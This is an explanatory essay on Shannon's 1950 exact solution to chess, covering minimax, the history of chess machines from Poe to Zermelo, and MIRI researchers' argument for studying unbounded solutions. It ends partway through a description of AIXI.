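# Shannon's exact solution to chess as a model for AI alignment research

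## Game trees, minimax and unlimited computing power

Shannon's exact solution to chess is a procedure for playing the game perfectly. A computer looks at every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Then it works backward from those endings to find the best first move. Claude Shannon described the procedure in a few sentences in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The procedure is correct, but Shannon noted that it is impractical because there are far too many lines to follow.

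Shannon's procedure could never run as it stood, so it would have been of little use to someone who wanted a chess opponent in 1950. But researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, later took it as a model for their own work on the dangers of advanced AI. They proposed to ask first how one would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, and then to look for a practical method.

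### AI alignment and MIRI

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and in keeping with human values. MIRI's researchers have mostly had in mind systems more intelligent than any person. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls such a system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. It describes three challenges: building an agent (a system that pursues goals) that keeps to its goals, stating beneficial goals formally, and making sure the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their mistakes.

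In the mid-2010s, the technical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was largely mathematics. Soares (2015) pointed out in *MIRI's Approach* that there was no smarter-than-human machine to experiment on, so anyone who wanted to start early had to start on paper. Chess interested MIRI's researchers as a precedent, because Shannon had an exact solution on paper in 1950, 47 years before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

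The comparison with chess dates from a time when MIRI was less pessimistic. It now describes its work as research and public outreach to help prevent human extinction, and does not expect the alignment problem to be solved in time. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wants a halt to the training of general-purpose AI systems, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*.

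### The game tree

A game tree is the branching diagram of all legal moves, replies and further replies from a starting position, called the root. At each position where the game continues, there is one branch for each legal move, leading to a new position. A position where the game is over has no branches and is called a leaf.

A ply is one move by one side. Chess players count a turn by White and a turn by Black as a single move, so "move 12" covers two plies. Shannon counts the same way, so a search "three moves deep" in his paper is six plies deep.

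Tic-tac-toe has a small game tree. The first player has nine squares to choose from, the second player has eight, and so on. If every game filled the board, there would be 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 possible games. Many games end sooner, with three in a row, so the tree has fewer leaves, exactly 255,168. An ordinary computer can visit them all in moments.

The chess tree has the same form, with two complications. First, a position includes more than the placement of the pieces. Shannon also lists whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which decides who may still castle), the last move (which decides whether a pawn may capture *en passant*), and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Second, two players could shuffle their pieces back and forth forever, which would make the tree endless. The fifty-move rule prevents this by making the game a draw after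 fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, so a position must include that count. Since the number of possible captures and pawn moves is limited, every line of play ends. Shannon put the longest possible game at 6,350 moves.

Chess also has no dice, and both players see everything that has happened. It follows that every position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win whatever Black does, Black can likewise force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Shannon took this result from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on game theory. He called it "of the nature of an existence theorem", meaning that each position has a class but the theorem gives no practical way to find out which. He thought the opening position was probably a draw, judging by masters' games, which are evidence but fall well short of a proof.

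### Minimax

Minimax is the rule that values a position by assuming that one side picks the highest value and the other the lowest, worked backward from the end of the tree. By convention high numbers are good for White and low numbers good for Black. The whole rule fits in three lines:

- At the end of the tree, a position has whatever value its result or an estimate gives it.
- Where it is White's turn, a position has the highest value among the positions White can move to.
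- Where it is Black's turn, a position has the lowest value among the positions Black can move to.

In an example tree of two plies, White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine leaves.

| White's move | Values after Black's three replies | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 6 | 1 |
| B | −7, 2, 3 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, 5 | −6 |

The three lowest values are those of a diagram in Shannon's paper; the other six are made up for illustration. Start at the leaves. If White plays A, Black can steer to 1, 4 or 6 and takes 1, the worst of the three for White. So A is worth 1. If White plays B, Black takes −7, and if White plays C, Black takes −6. Now go up one ply to White's own choice, between 1, −7 and −6. The highest is 1, so White plays A, and the position at the root is worth 1. In one line:

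max( min(1, 4, 6), min(−7, 2, 3), min(−6, 0, 5) ) = max(1, −7, −6) = 1

In this tree, a player who simply aimed for the highest value would also play A, since the 6 is there. But if the 5 after C were a 50, that player would switch to C, and Black would answer with the reply worth −6. Minimax would still choose A, because the lowest value after C would still be −6. Playing A guarantees White at least 1 whatever Black replies, and a weaker reply leads to 4 or 6.

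Deeper trees only require repeating these two steps. With four plies, one takes the lowest value over Black's second replies, then the highest over White's second moves, then the lowest over Black's first replies, and then the highest over White's first moves. The order matters because each player chooses after seeing the earlier moves.

### Exact values and estimates

Minimax calculates the value of a position from the numbers at the leaves of the game tree. If the tree runs to the end of every game, these numbers come from the rules of chess: +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win. Working backward from them determines whether each earlier position is won, drawn or lost. A player who always moves to a position with the best available value for their side never turns a won position into a draw or loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

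Some games have a shortcut that makes the tree unnecessary. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and in the usual version whoever takes the last match wins. To test a position, Shannon writes the pile sizes in binary, one under the other, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move is in a losing position; otherwise that player can win. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of three. That leaves 001, 100 and 101, with an even count in every column, so the opponent is in a losing position. Westinghouse exhibited a machine at the New York World's Fair that played Nim perfectly.

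Nobody knew of such a formula for chess in 1950, and Shannon thought there probably never would be one. He instead used chess players' rules of thumb to build an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is without searching to the end of the game. His example counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts Black's total from White's. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point from its side's total, and each legal move adds a tenth. The king counts 200, so that losing it outweighs all other losses combined.

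Suppose White has an extra rook, while Black has an extra knight and an extra pawn. White's material score is 5 − 3 − 1 = +1. If Black also has ten more legal moves than White, the score drops by 10 × 0.1 = 1, to zero. Shannon called the smaller coefficients rough estimates and acknowledged that particular positions probably contradict any such principle.

The numbers in the table above must be estimates of this sort, since an exact evaluation never gives a 4 or a −7. On Shannon's scale, a value of 1 means White comes out about a pawn ahead. Exact values don't measure the size of an advantage, because to a perfect player even the smallest winning advantage is as good as checkmate on the next move. Shannon joked that two such players would sit down and survey the pieces, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

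Minimax works backward through the tree in the same way whether it starts from exact values at the end of the game or from estimates a few plies down. It yields perfect play from exact values, but when it starts from estimates, the quality of play depends on those estimates and on the search depth.

### Unbounded solutions and practical algorithms

Shannon estimated the size of the full tree by assuming about 30 legal moves in a typical position. A move by White and a reply by Black then give roughly 30 × 30, or about 1,000, possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves before someone resigns, so there are around 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, lines. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one line per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years. He also considered a "dictionary" listing the correct move for every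 possible position, which would need about 10⁴³ entries.

Shannon's full search is an unbounded solution, meaning a fully specified program that would solve a problem if computing power were unlimited. "Fully specified" means that a programmer could write down every step. An instruction to play the move with the greatest merit is not fully specified unless it comes with a way of calculating merit. The full search lists the legal moves, makes each one, repeats this until the game is over, scores the result, and takes the highest and lowest values on the way back. A short program can contain all of these steps, and the only obstacle is how long it would take to run.

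A practical algorithm is a program that solves a problem well enough on a computer that can be built. MIRI's writers call it a bounded solution. What counts as "well enough" depends on the goal. Shannon wanted a skilful game, perhaps at the level of a good human player. Deep Blue was a practical algorithm for chess, though it did not search the full tree or play perfectly.

Whether an exact program is practical depends on the problem and the machine. Searching the full game tree is practical for tic-tac-toe but hopeless for chess. The "unlimited" computing power that chess requires is still finite, because the full search would end after a finite number of steps. Writers on alignment sometimes make a much stronger assumption by using ideal programs that no finite computer could run.

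### Other idealizations

Unlimited computing power is easy to confuse with other simplifications, because theorists often make several at once. They may assume that an agent knows its environment perfectly, or that it can simulate the environment in full, which requires the agent to be larger than the environment or the environment to be very simple. They may also assume that the environment does not change while the agent thinks, and that the agent and the environment affect each other only through the agent's inputs and outputs.

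None of these follows from having a bigger computer. In Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which the players do not see each other's moves, a player with unlimited computing power could work out the best policy given that ignorance, but would still not know where the enemy queen stood. Similarly, a robot in a kitchen does not know what is in a closed cupboard until it looks, however fast its processor. If its computer sits in the same room, a complete simulation of the kitchen would have to contain the computer that runs the simulation. The robot can also drop a pan on that computer, which would be impossible if the agent were separate from its world. Soares and Fallenstein describe the systems that concern them as likewise being parts of the universe they act on.

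In chess, all four assumptions are true or nearly so. The rules are known and short, the program can reproduce any position exactly, the board does not change until someone moves (although a tournament clock runs), and no legal move damages the machine that chose it. Shannon's exact solution requires only one large unrealistic assumption, which is unlimited computing power.

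## From Poe to Shannon: how the exact solution to chess was reached

### Poe and the Mechanical Turk

In 1769 the Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Mechanical Turk, a figure in Turkish dress that sat at a cabinet full of machinery and played chess against all comers. A strong player hidden inside the cabinet made the moves. By the 1830s the Turk belonged to Johann Maelzel, a showman who toured the United States with it. Edgar Allan Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia, a few weeks before he published an essay about it, according to the website History of Information.

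Poe correctly concluded in *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836) that a person operated the Turk. He relied partly on close observation of the machine and partly on a general argument that no machine could play chess.

In his general argument, Poe compared chess with arithmetic. The English mathematician Charles Babbage had designed the Difference Engine to compute and print mathematical tables. Poe found this remarkable but easy to believe, because each step in a calculation follows from the data, so an engineer can arrange wheels to go through the steps in order. By contrast, he wrote, "No one move in chess necessarily follows any one other." Different spectators would advise different moves, and even if the machine's moves were fixed in advance, the opponent's free choices would keep upsetting them. Poe saw no analogy between a chess player and Babbage's machine, and he thought one could prove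 the point mathematically.

The rules of chess usually allow many moves, but a designer can add a rule for picking one of them. Shannon's crude example is to number the legal moves in some standard order and always play the first. A machine that did this would play terrible chess, but each of its moves would follow from the position as strictly as a sum follows from the numbers added. The machine can also respond to an opponent whose moves it can't predict, as long as its rule covers every position that could come up.

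Poe published his observations of the Turk as a numbered list in the Southern Literary Messenger. The Turk took irregular amounts of time to move. Its left shoulder stirred about two seconds before the arm moved. It rolled its eyes and shook its head only when the next move was obvious, which suggested to Poe that in hard positions the man inside was too busy thinking to work the levers. The Turk also sometimes lost, whereas a pure machine, Poe wrote, "would always win". He reasoned that once an inventor had found the principle by which a machine could play chess, extending it would let the machine win one game, and extending it further would let the machine win every game.

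Shannon criticizes this last argument. In the introduction to his 1950 paper, he remarks that most writers on the Turk correctly inferred a hidden player, though often by fallacious reasoning. His example is Poe's assumption that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally, which he calls a non sequitur. He does not mention the argument that no chess move follows necessarily from another. Alignment researchers tell the story differently. Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)*, an article on a website of explanatory essays, quotes the argument about necessity at length and suggests that Poe lacked the insight about search trees, a later criticism that is not Shannon's.

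Poe was wrong about the machine that always wins, but less wrong than Shannon's summary suggests. He claimed only that winning every game was no harder than winning one "as regards the principle of the operations necessary". In principle, a program that searches three moves ahead performs the same operations as one that searches to the end of the game. The second performs them many more times, and Poe did not ask how many more. He also overlooked draws. If the opening position is a draw, even a perfect machine will not beat an opponent who makes no mistakes.

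### Babbage's automaton for games of skill

Babbage came to the opposite conclusion from Poe. By then he had moved on from the Difference Engine to a much more general design, the Analytical Engine. According to a paper in a collection edited by Rathbone (1952), work on the Difference Engine stopped early in 1833 and Babbage discovered the new principle about a year later, roughly two years before Poe's essay. In the new machine, one set of cards specified the operations and another specified the numbers to perform them on, so the same machine could carry out many different calculations.

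L. F. Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published a description of the Analytical Engine in 1842. He wrote that such a machine had to exclude all trial and guesswork, which is close to Poe's view of what machinery can do. His translator, Ada Lovelace, added a footnote warning readers not to take this too strictly. She wrote that the engine could find out which of several possible contingencies had occurred and then shape "its future course accordingly". Its next step could therefore depend on what it had found so far, unlike the fixed sequence of steps Poe imagined.

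In *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864), Babbage recalls that he turned to games after Menabrea's account had appeared in English. He wanted to test his principles on an entirely new kind of question, and chose to design a machine that could play a game of pure skill. He first asked people of every class and age whether such games required human reason, and almost all of them thought so. A few who knew some mathematics accepted that a machine might play such games in theory, but denied that anyone could build one, because even the simplest games had too many combinations.

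Babbage decided that an automaton could play any game of skill. The problem comes down to finding the best move in any given position. If the automaton can do that, it can answer whatever the opponent plays, and it will win from any winnable starting position. Poe had thought that the opponent's will would disarrange the machine, but in Babbage's scheme the opponent's reply only supplies the next position to work on.

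Babbage's automaton finds the best move by working through a list of questions. It checks that the position is possible and that neither side has already won. If it can win on its next move, it does so. If the opponent could win on their next move, it prevents this if it can. Otherwise, it looks for a move that would give it two different ways of winning on its following turn. The last step, for when none of these applies, is that the automaton "must look forward to three or more successive moves".

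The early questions settle many positions in tic-tac-toe, which Babbage called tit-tat-to, but very few in chess, where the automaton would nearly always have to look further ahead. Babbage had the idea of moves, replies and further replies, but he gave no general rule like minimax for comparing lines of play by carrying results back from the end of each line to the first move.

He also greatly underestimated the computation required. He allowed a hundred moves on each side for the longest game of chess and found that the Analytical Engine had many more combinations than chess required. He gives no calculation, but he may have been counting the settings of the engine's wheels. With Shannon's figure of 30 legal moves per position, a game of 200 plies has about 30²⁰⁰, or 10²⁹⁵, possible lines. A machine with 300 ten-digit wheels has more settings than that, 10³⁰⁰. But it can only be in one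 setting at a time, so the number of settings doesn't show that it has time to examine every line.

Babbage also worked out a problem that bears directly on Poe's argument. When two moves are equally good, a machine with no way to choose between them would try to make both. Babbage's machine would keep a count of the games it had won, then play the first move if the count was even and the second if it was odd. With three equally good moves, it would divide the count by three and choose according to the remainder. Babbage thought a spectator might watch for a long time before discovering the principle. The choice would look free even though the machine's record and the position on the board determined it.

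Babbage hoped to raise money for the Analytical Engine by exhibiting a tit-tat-to machine with figures of two children, a lamb and a cock that crowed when one of the children won. But he learned that a talking machine and a machine that composed Latin verses had both lost money, while the most profitable exhibition in years had been General Tom Thumb, a very short performer. He gave up the plan because it would have taken too much of his time. His claim about games did reach the public when The Spectator discussed it in July 1864.

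### Torres y Quevedo's rook endgame

The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that played a single chess ending, in which it had a king and a rook against a human opponent's lone king, and it gave checkmate. He developed it from 1912 and showed it at the Sorbonne in Paris in 1914, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. According to ChessBase's *Torres y Quevedo's Rook Endgame Automaton*, electrical sensors detected the opponent's moves and a mechanical arm made the replies.

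The white king always started on a8 and the white rook on b7, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The opponent could put the black king on any legal square of the first six ranks and then move it freely. Google Arts & Culture's *The Chess Player*, from the Torres Quevedo Museum, explains that Torres y Quevedo wanted a machine that could observe its opponent's freely chosen moves and respond appropriately. Poe had argued that such free choices would defeat any machine. Torres y Quevedo also acknowledged in a 1913 essay that he was following Babbage, according to JF Ptak Science Books.

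The machine chose its moves by applying fixed rules to the position on the board, without searching through lines of play. One such rule might be to move the rook to the far side of the board if the black king attacks it. Rules like these are enough because the ending is so simple, which is why Shannon called the problem relatively easy. He still thought the idea quite advanced for its time.

The rules always led to checkmate but often took longer than necessary. How much longer is uncertain. Hackaday's *The Chess Computer from 1912* (2023) gives a maximum of 63 moves, while the Chessprogramming wiki cites the chess writer David Levy for a figure below 50. If the machine sometimes needed 63 moves, an opponent could have claimed a draw under the fifty-move rule, so it did not play even this ending perfectly. Shannon wrote that it forced mate "in few moves", which seems to overstate its speed.

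Torres y Quevedo's machine played a chess endgame almost forty years before Shannon's paper, and it did so without a search tree. The usual retelling leaves this out. Arbital goes from Poe's mistake to the idea of search trees, as though no chess machine could have been built before then.

### Zermelo's theorem and backward induction

The mathematical half of the exact solution came from people who were not trying to build anything. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician best known for his work in set theory, published a short paper on chess. Many textbooks credit him with proving that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force at least a draw. Many add that he proved it by backward induction, which means working back from the end of the game. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated Zermelo's paper into English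 and showed that this account is only partly right.

Zermelo wanted to know whether one could define the value of a position mathematically, without appealing to psychological notions such as a perfect player. He defined a winning position by means of sets of lines of play. White can force a win within *r* plies if and only if there is a non-empty set of lines with these properties:

- Every line in the set ends in a win for White within *r* plies.
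- Wherever Black makes a move in one of these lines and could have made a different one, the set also contains a line that is the same up to that point and continues with the different move.

For example, suppose White plays A, and Black has two possible replies, X and Y. White mates with M after X and with N after Y. The set that contains A–X–M and A–Y–N satisfies both conditions, so White has a forced win in three plies. A–X–M alone does not satisfy the second condition, because Black could have played Y. Under this definition, a forced win must work against every reply the opponent could make. Zermelo gave a similar definition for positions in which White can put off defeat forever, and he counted endless play as a draw because he assumed no rule that stops the game.

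Zermelo was mainly interested in how long a win takes. He claimed that a player who can force a win never needs more moves than there are possible positions. If a win took longer, some position would have to occur twice. That player could play at the first occurrence as they had at the second, and win sooner.

The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König found a gap in this argument in 1927. It assumes that Black would also play the same way at both occurrences, but the claim has to hold for everything Black might do. Zermelo supplied a new proof in an appendix to König's paper. Soon afterwards, László Kalmár showed that Zermelo's original idea could work. He proved that a player who can force a win can do so without any position occurring twice. Schwalbe and Walker credit Kalmár with clearly stating the result that textbooks now call Zermelo's theorem. Larson (2010), in *Zermelo 1913*, also finds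 that the theorem follows from Zermelo's claims, but that his arguments for those claims are incomplete.

Zermelo did not use backward induction, and he wrote that his paper did not deal with any method of practical play. His definition specifies what a winning position is but not how to find out whether a particular position is one. He did not turn the definition into an unbounded solution. Because there is a limit on how long a win can take, a reader could have done so by listing all lines up to that length, forming every possible set of them, and testing each set against the two conditions.

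Schwalbe and Walker think the first proof by backward induction was in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Von Neumann had known about the earlier work on chess. In the 1920s he suggested to König that König's theorem applied to games, and he conjectured the result about winning positions that König then proved. But in his own 1928 paper, von Neumann asked how a player should behave to do well, while Zermelo, König and Kalmár had mainly asked how quickly a player in a winning position could win.

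### What Poe lacked

By the time von Neumann and Morgenstern's book appeared, there was also a theory of what machines could do. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing had described an idealized machine that could carry out any calculation, given suitable instructions. Poe may have gone wrong because he had no concept of a search tree, or because he had no concept of general computation.

Arbital favors the search tree, with some justification. Poe noticed that the possibilities multiply as a game goes on, and he concluded that no mechanism could handle them because no move necessarily follows from the one before. Someone with the idea of a search tree would have seen the same possibilities as cases to work through. Without some such idea, Poe could not have described a program for perfect play, however powerful his machine.

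But Poe claimed that no machine could play chess at all, and refuting that requires much less. Torres y Quevedo's machine had a rule for choosing a move in each position, and parts that responded to the position on the board. It had no search tree and was not a general-purpose computer. The missing idea was that a machine's next step can depend on circumstances its designer did not know in advance. Lovelace's footnote described such a machine, but it appeared several years after Poe's essay. Poe drew a conclusion about all machines from comparing the Turk with a machine for computing tables.

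A few rules cover a rook ending, but nobody had a comparable set of rules for a whole game. To play a whole game well, a machine needs a way to choose among continuations when no simple rule settles the choice, and general computation does not provide one. Babbage had designed a general-purpose machine and considered using it for chess, but he did not work out how to choose among long lines of play. Zermelo precisely defined a winning position but did not discuss machines. To say that a computer could play perfect chess, Shannon needed two things, neither of which follows from the other: a way to calculate the value of a position and a machine that could carry out the calculation.

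### The exact solution in Shannon's paper

Shannon dated his manuscript October 1948, presented it at a convention in New York in March 1949 and published it a year later. His references include von Neumann and Morgenstern's book and a 1914 French article on Torres y Quevedo's machine, but not Babbage, Zermelo or Turing.

Shannon describes the exact solution in one paragraph, in the second of his paper's eight sections. He could rely on the fifty-move rule to end every line of play, whereas Zermelo had to allow for games that go on forever. Shannon says the solution is possible "in principle", and in the same paragraph he begins to show that it is impractical.

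Shannon's figure of about 30 legal moves came from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had averaged it over many master games. He considered his total of 10¹²⁰ lines conservative, since the machine would have to continue to checkmate, past the point where players resign.

At one line per microsecond, the search would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years, and faster computers do not make it practical. In the lecture slides *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950*, Hsu (2025) estimates that modern hardware is about 10⁸ times as fast as the machine Shannon imagined. At that speed, the search would still take about 3 × 10⁹⁸ years.

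Shannon estimated the number of entries in the dictionary of correct moves as

64! / (32! × (8!)² × (2!)⁶) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁴², or roughly 10⁴³.

This is the number of ways to place all 32 pieces on 64 squares, treating each side's eight pawns as interchangeable, and likewise its pairs of rooks, knights and bishops. As Hsu points out, the formula leaves out every position that follows a capture and ignores promotion. It also includes impossible positions, such as those with pawns on their own back rank. The figure is therefore rough, but no plausible correction would make the dictionary small enough to store. The dictionary would also need a source of correct moves, and Shannon could only suggest the full search or a chess master.

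In the same section he proves, without a search, a small theorem about perfect play. If the rules allowed a player to pass, White could always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, he plays it. Otherwise he passes, and Black faces the mirror image of White's position, so Black has no winning move either. The proof does not show which first move White should play, or even whether he should pass. It also does not apply to real chess, where passing is illegal.

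Shannon relied on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and did not present the exact solution as a discovery. He ended the section by setting aside perfect chess as impractical and merely legal chess as trivial, leaving the problem of playing a skilful game.

Shannon chose chess because he hoped a good chess program would lead to programs for other tasks. He listed machines that could design electrical filters, route telephone calls, translate languages, make decisions in simplified military operations and orchestrate melodies. He wrote that solutions to these tasks range in quality from best to worst, rather than being simply right or wrong. People might be satisfied with a machine that designed good filters, even if the filters were not always the best possible. Shannon was therefore looking for approximate methods from the first page of the paper.

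### Type A and type B

The remaining six sections concern programs that a computer could actually run. Both of Shannon's main strategies depend on the evaluation function. He offered his formula only as an illustration, and in an appendix he listed more features it might include: passed pawns, rooks on open files, advanced knights, attacks on squares near the king, and pinned pieces. He expected programmers would have to determine the weights by experiment.

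The formula only makes sense in quiet positions, where no exchange of pieces is under way. If White captures Black's queen in the middle of an exchange, White is a queen ahead only until Black recaptures, so an evaluation made at that moment is worthless.

In this part of the paper, Shannon presented human play, rather than a shortened exact search, as the model for minimax with estimates. A chess player follows a number of variations until each one reaches a fairly quiet position, judges those positions, and picks the variation that comes out best, assuming the opponent is trying to make it come out badly. Shannon then wrote this as a formula with alternating maxima and minima. The paper does not show whether the exact solution had suggested the method to him first.

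Shannon's type A strategy is a full-width search, in which the program examines every legal move to a fixed depth and then applies the evaluation function. He broke the program into ten parts. One part makes a move, six list the possible moves of each kind of piece, another combines these into a list of all legal moves, another evaluates positions, and a master program does the maximizing and minimizing. The program stores the board as a list of 64 numbers, from 6 for a white king to −6 for a black king, with 0 for an empty square. Shannon estimated that about 3,000 bits of memory would be enough for positions and temporary results in a search three moves deep.

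With the first eight parts alone, a computer could play legal chess by picking moves at random. Shannon played against this strategy and could usually checkmate it in four or five moves. He estimated that random play would beat Mikhail Botvinnik, then the world champion, with a probability of around 10⁻⁷⁵.

A complete type A program would play much better than that, but Shannon expected it to be slow and weak. Three moves by each side lead to about 10⁹ positions. At one microsecond per position, which he considered very optimistic, the machine would need more than 16 minutes for each move and about ten hours for its half of a forty-move game. It would also stop searching after exactly three moves, even if a king was in check or the players were halfway through an exchange.

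People can choose a move after considering far fewer positions. De Groot asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move. In the experiment Shannon reproduces, a master looked at 16 variations, from one to nine plies long. He considered 44 positions in all, compared with the billion in a type A search.

Shannon therefore proposed a type B strategy, or selective search, which differs from type A in two ways. First, the program searches until it reaches a quiet position, looking at least two moves ahead and at most about ten. A simple test marks a position as not quiet if, for instance, a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one, or a piece has more attackers than defenders.

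Second, the program examines only moves that seem worth the time. Another formula gives each move a priority. Checks, captures and attacks score high because they leave the opponent few good replies, while defensive moves score lower. The program considers all of its own first moves but only the more forceful replies, and it becomes stricter as it looks further ahead. Shannon saw that a filter that is too strict would discard very strong moves that can look like blunders, such as leaving a piece open to capture when the opponent cannot safely take it.

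Shannon preferred type B. He believed a computer using it would play a fairly strong game at about human speed. He expected it to have some advantages over people, such as freedom from simple blunders, laziness and overconfidence. Its main weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. He considered adding a second program that would adjust the weights in the evaluation function based on the results of past games, but the methods he knew of did not seem very practical.

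Shannon also tested some of his ideas by building an electric chess player out of relays in 1949. It could handle up to six pieces, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*. It took ten to fifteen seconds to reply to a move, and included a random element so that it would not always play the same way. In his paper, Shannon suggested a similar random element for choosing between moves of nearly equal value, so that an opponent could not win the same game repeatedly. Babbage had used a count of past victories for a related purpose.

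Shannon thought even type B relied too much on brute force. He compared it to a beginner who knows a few principles and has enormous energy for calculation but no experience. A master recognizes hundreds or thousands of standard situations and uses them to decide what to calculate. Shannon thought a program based on such patterns would be much more efficient, if someone could describe each pattern exactly enough for a computer. He believed programs should calculate more than human players do rather than copy them, since computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognizing things. But the number of variations grows about a thousandfold with every move and reply, so he expected even a little selection to make a great difference. Most early chess programmers agreed with him, and type B remained the more popular strategy until the 1970s.

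## The argument alignment researchers drew from chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, and Nate Soares developed the argument from chess in the mid-2010s. Arbital's index *By Editor* lists Yudkowsky as the editor of "Methodology of unbounded analysis". The index gives no date for the article, but some of the other pages it lists are from 2016. Soares made his case in *MIRI's Approach* (27 July 2015), and he and Fallenstein made a similar one in MIRI's research agenda. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) includes part of an email in which Yudkowsky described how he expected progress to happen. The Open Philanthropy Project was considering a grant to MIRI.

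These texts contain four claims:

- The necessity claim: if you cannot say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, you cannot solve it with limited power.
- The understanding claim: if you can state an unbounded solution, you have understood what kind of work the problem requires.
- The guidance claim: the concepts in an unbounded solution carry over to practical algorithms.
- The precedence claim: unbounded solutions usually come before practical algorithms.

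The writers don't list the claims this way, and they are more confident of some than of others. A reader can accept one claim and reject another. For example, someone might agree that Shannon understood chess in 1950 but deny that his full search helped anyone write a good program.

### Necessity

Arbital's article on the Mechanical Turk has the strongest wording of the necessity claim. It says that someone who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power "definitely can't solve it using bounded computing power". In one sense this is trivially true, because anyone with a practical algorithm could also run it on an infinitely powerful computer. The claim is substantive only if it means that a programmer must be able to state an ideal program before writing a practical one.

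Soares makes a more careful claim in *MIRI's Approach*. He writes that people who can't say how to write a program for an arbitrarily large computer "probably aren't yet ready to design a practical approximation" of the brute-force solution, and are likely to lack some important concepts. "Probably" allows for exceptions, and the claim covers only approximations of a brute-force solution. Some practical programs are not approximations of this kind, such as Torres y Quevedo's endgame machine, which followed fixed rules and approximated no search.

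Soares and Fallenstein make a strong claim and then a weaker one. They write that before designing practical chess algorithms "it is necessary to possess" a description of the problem in terms of trees and backtracking. (Backtracking means following one line of play to its end, then returning to the last position with an untried move.) Two sentences later, they write that without these ideas it would be "quite difficult to justify confidence in a chess heuristic", meaning a rule of thumb for choosing moves. The second claim is weaker because it is about knowing why a program works, and a programmer could write a good program without knowing that.

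For MIRI's purposes, the weaker version matters more. Soares accepts that researchers on neural networks "could probably have gotten quite far" without formal probability theory by inventing rough substitutes, but he thinks they would have had more trouble making their programs highly reliable. Likewise, Soares and Fallenstein think that people might build a superintelligent system out of heuristics they barely understand, but they doubt that anyone could then align it. They claim that people need the theory to make such a system safe and to know that it is, not that powerful AI is impossible without an unbounded solution.

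### Understanding

According to Arbital, a person who can't state a program that solves a problem in principle is "in some sense confused about the nature of the cognitive work" it takes. This is easier to accept than the converse, that a person who can state such a program understands the work. A student who can't write out a proof probably doesn't understand it, but one who can may have memorized it.

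Soares comes closer to the understanding claim. He expects researchers who understand a problem formally to be better placed to make practical progress, because they can be sure what the problem is, notice holes in their reasoning and tell whether they are getting anywhere. His example is the AI company DeepMind, whose founders gave four signs that the time was right to begin work on artificial general intelligence. One was that Shane Legg, a co-founder, had completed his thesis. In Soares's reading, the thesis helped show how to solve a broad class of learning problems in principle, and so showed that the field understood them well enough to begin practical work. The example is evidence of what DeepMind's founders believed, but it doesn't show how much the theory helped them later.

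Yudkowsky allows exceptions to the claim, warning that some unbounded solutions leave out the confusing part of a problem and provide no insight.

### Two classes of open problem

Soares divides the open problems of AI by whether we would know how to solve them with unlimited computing power, though he calls the division imperfect. We know how to solve some of them in principle but not in practice, as with perfect chess. We don't yet know how to solve the others even in principle.

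Soares thinks most AI researchers work on problems they already know how to solve by brute force. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had recently made many of these problems practical to solve. Solving them makes AI systems more capable, but he considers this work less important for keeping very capable systems aligned with human interests. MIRI chose to work on problems nobody could solve even in principle.

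To find them, Soares asks which problems we still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if we had a huge computer and only wanted the system to pursue a very simple goal. He then keeps the problems that researchers can do useful mathematics on now, that ordinary AI research is unlikely to address, and that would be unsafe to leave to a machine. He compares the method to the common practice in mathematics and computer science of reducing a hard problem to one people already know how to solve.

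### The indestructible box and AIXI

Computer vision is one of Soares's examples of a problem that we can solve in principle. In his example, an indestructible box repeatedly shows a program pictures, asks questions about them, waits for answers and scores their accuracy. Soares says we know how to write a program that would become very good at answering, given enough computing power. The same program would work for language if the box produced conversations and asked questions about them. He acknowledged in 2015 that natural language processing was still nowhere near solved in practice.

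Soares describes the program as a bounded version of AIXI. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's uncomputable definition of an agent that maximizes reward in any computable environment, which means any environment whose responses some computer program could produce. Hutter started from a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, in which a reasoner sees a sequence one bit at a time and predicts the bits to come. Hutter's agent also acts. On each turn it produces one output and receives one input, which includes a reward in the form of a number. AIXI chooses its output as follows:

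1. Consider every program that could be producing the inputs.
2. Discard the programs that disagree with what has happened so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more.
4. For every possible plan, including how to respond to later inputs, work out the total reward each program predicts, and average these totals by weight.
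5. Take the first action of the plan with the highest average.

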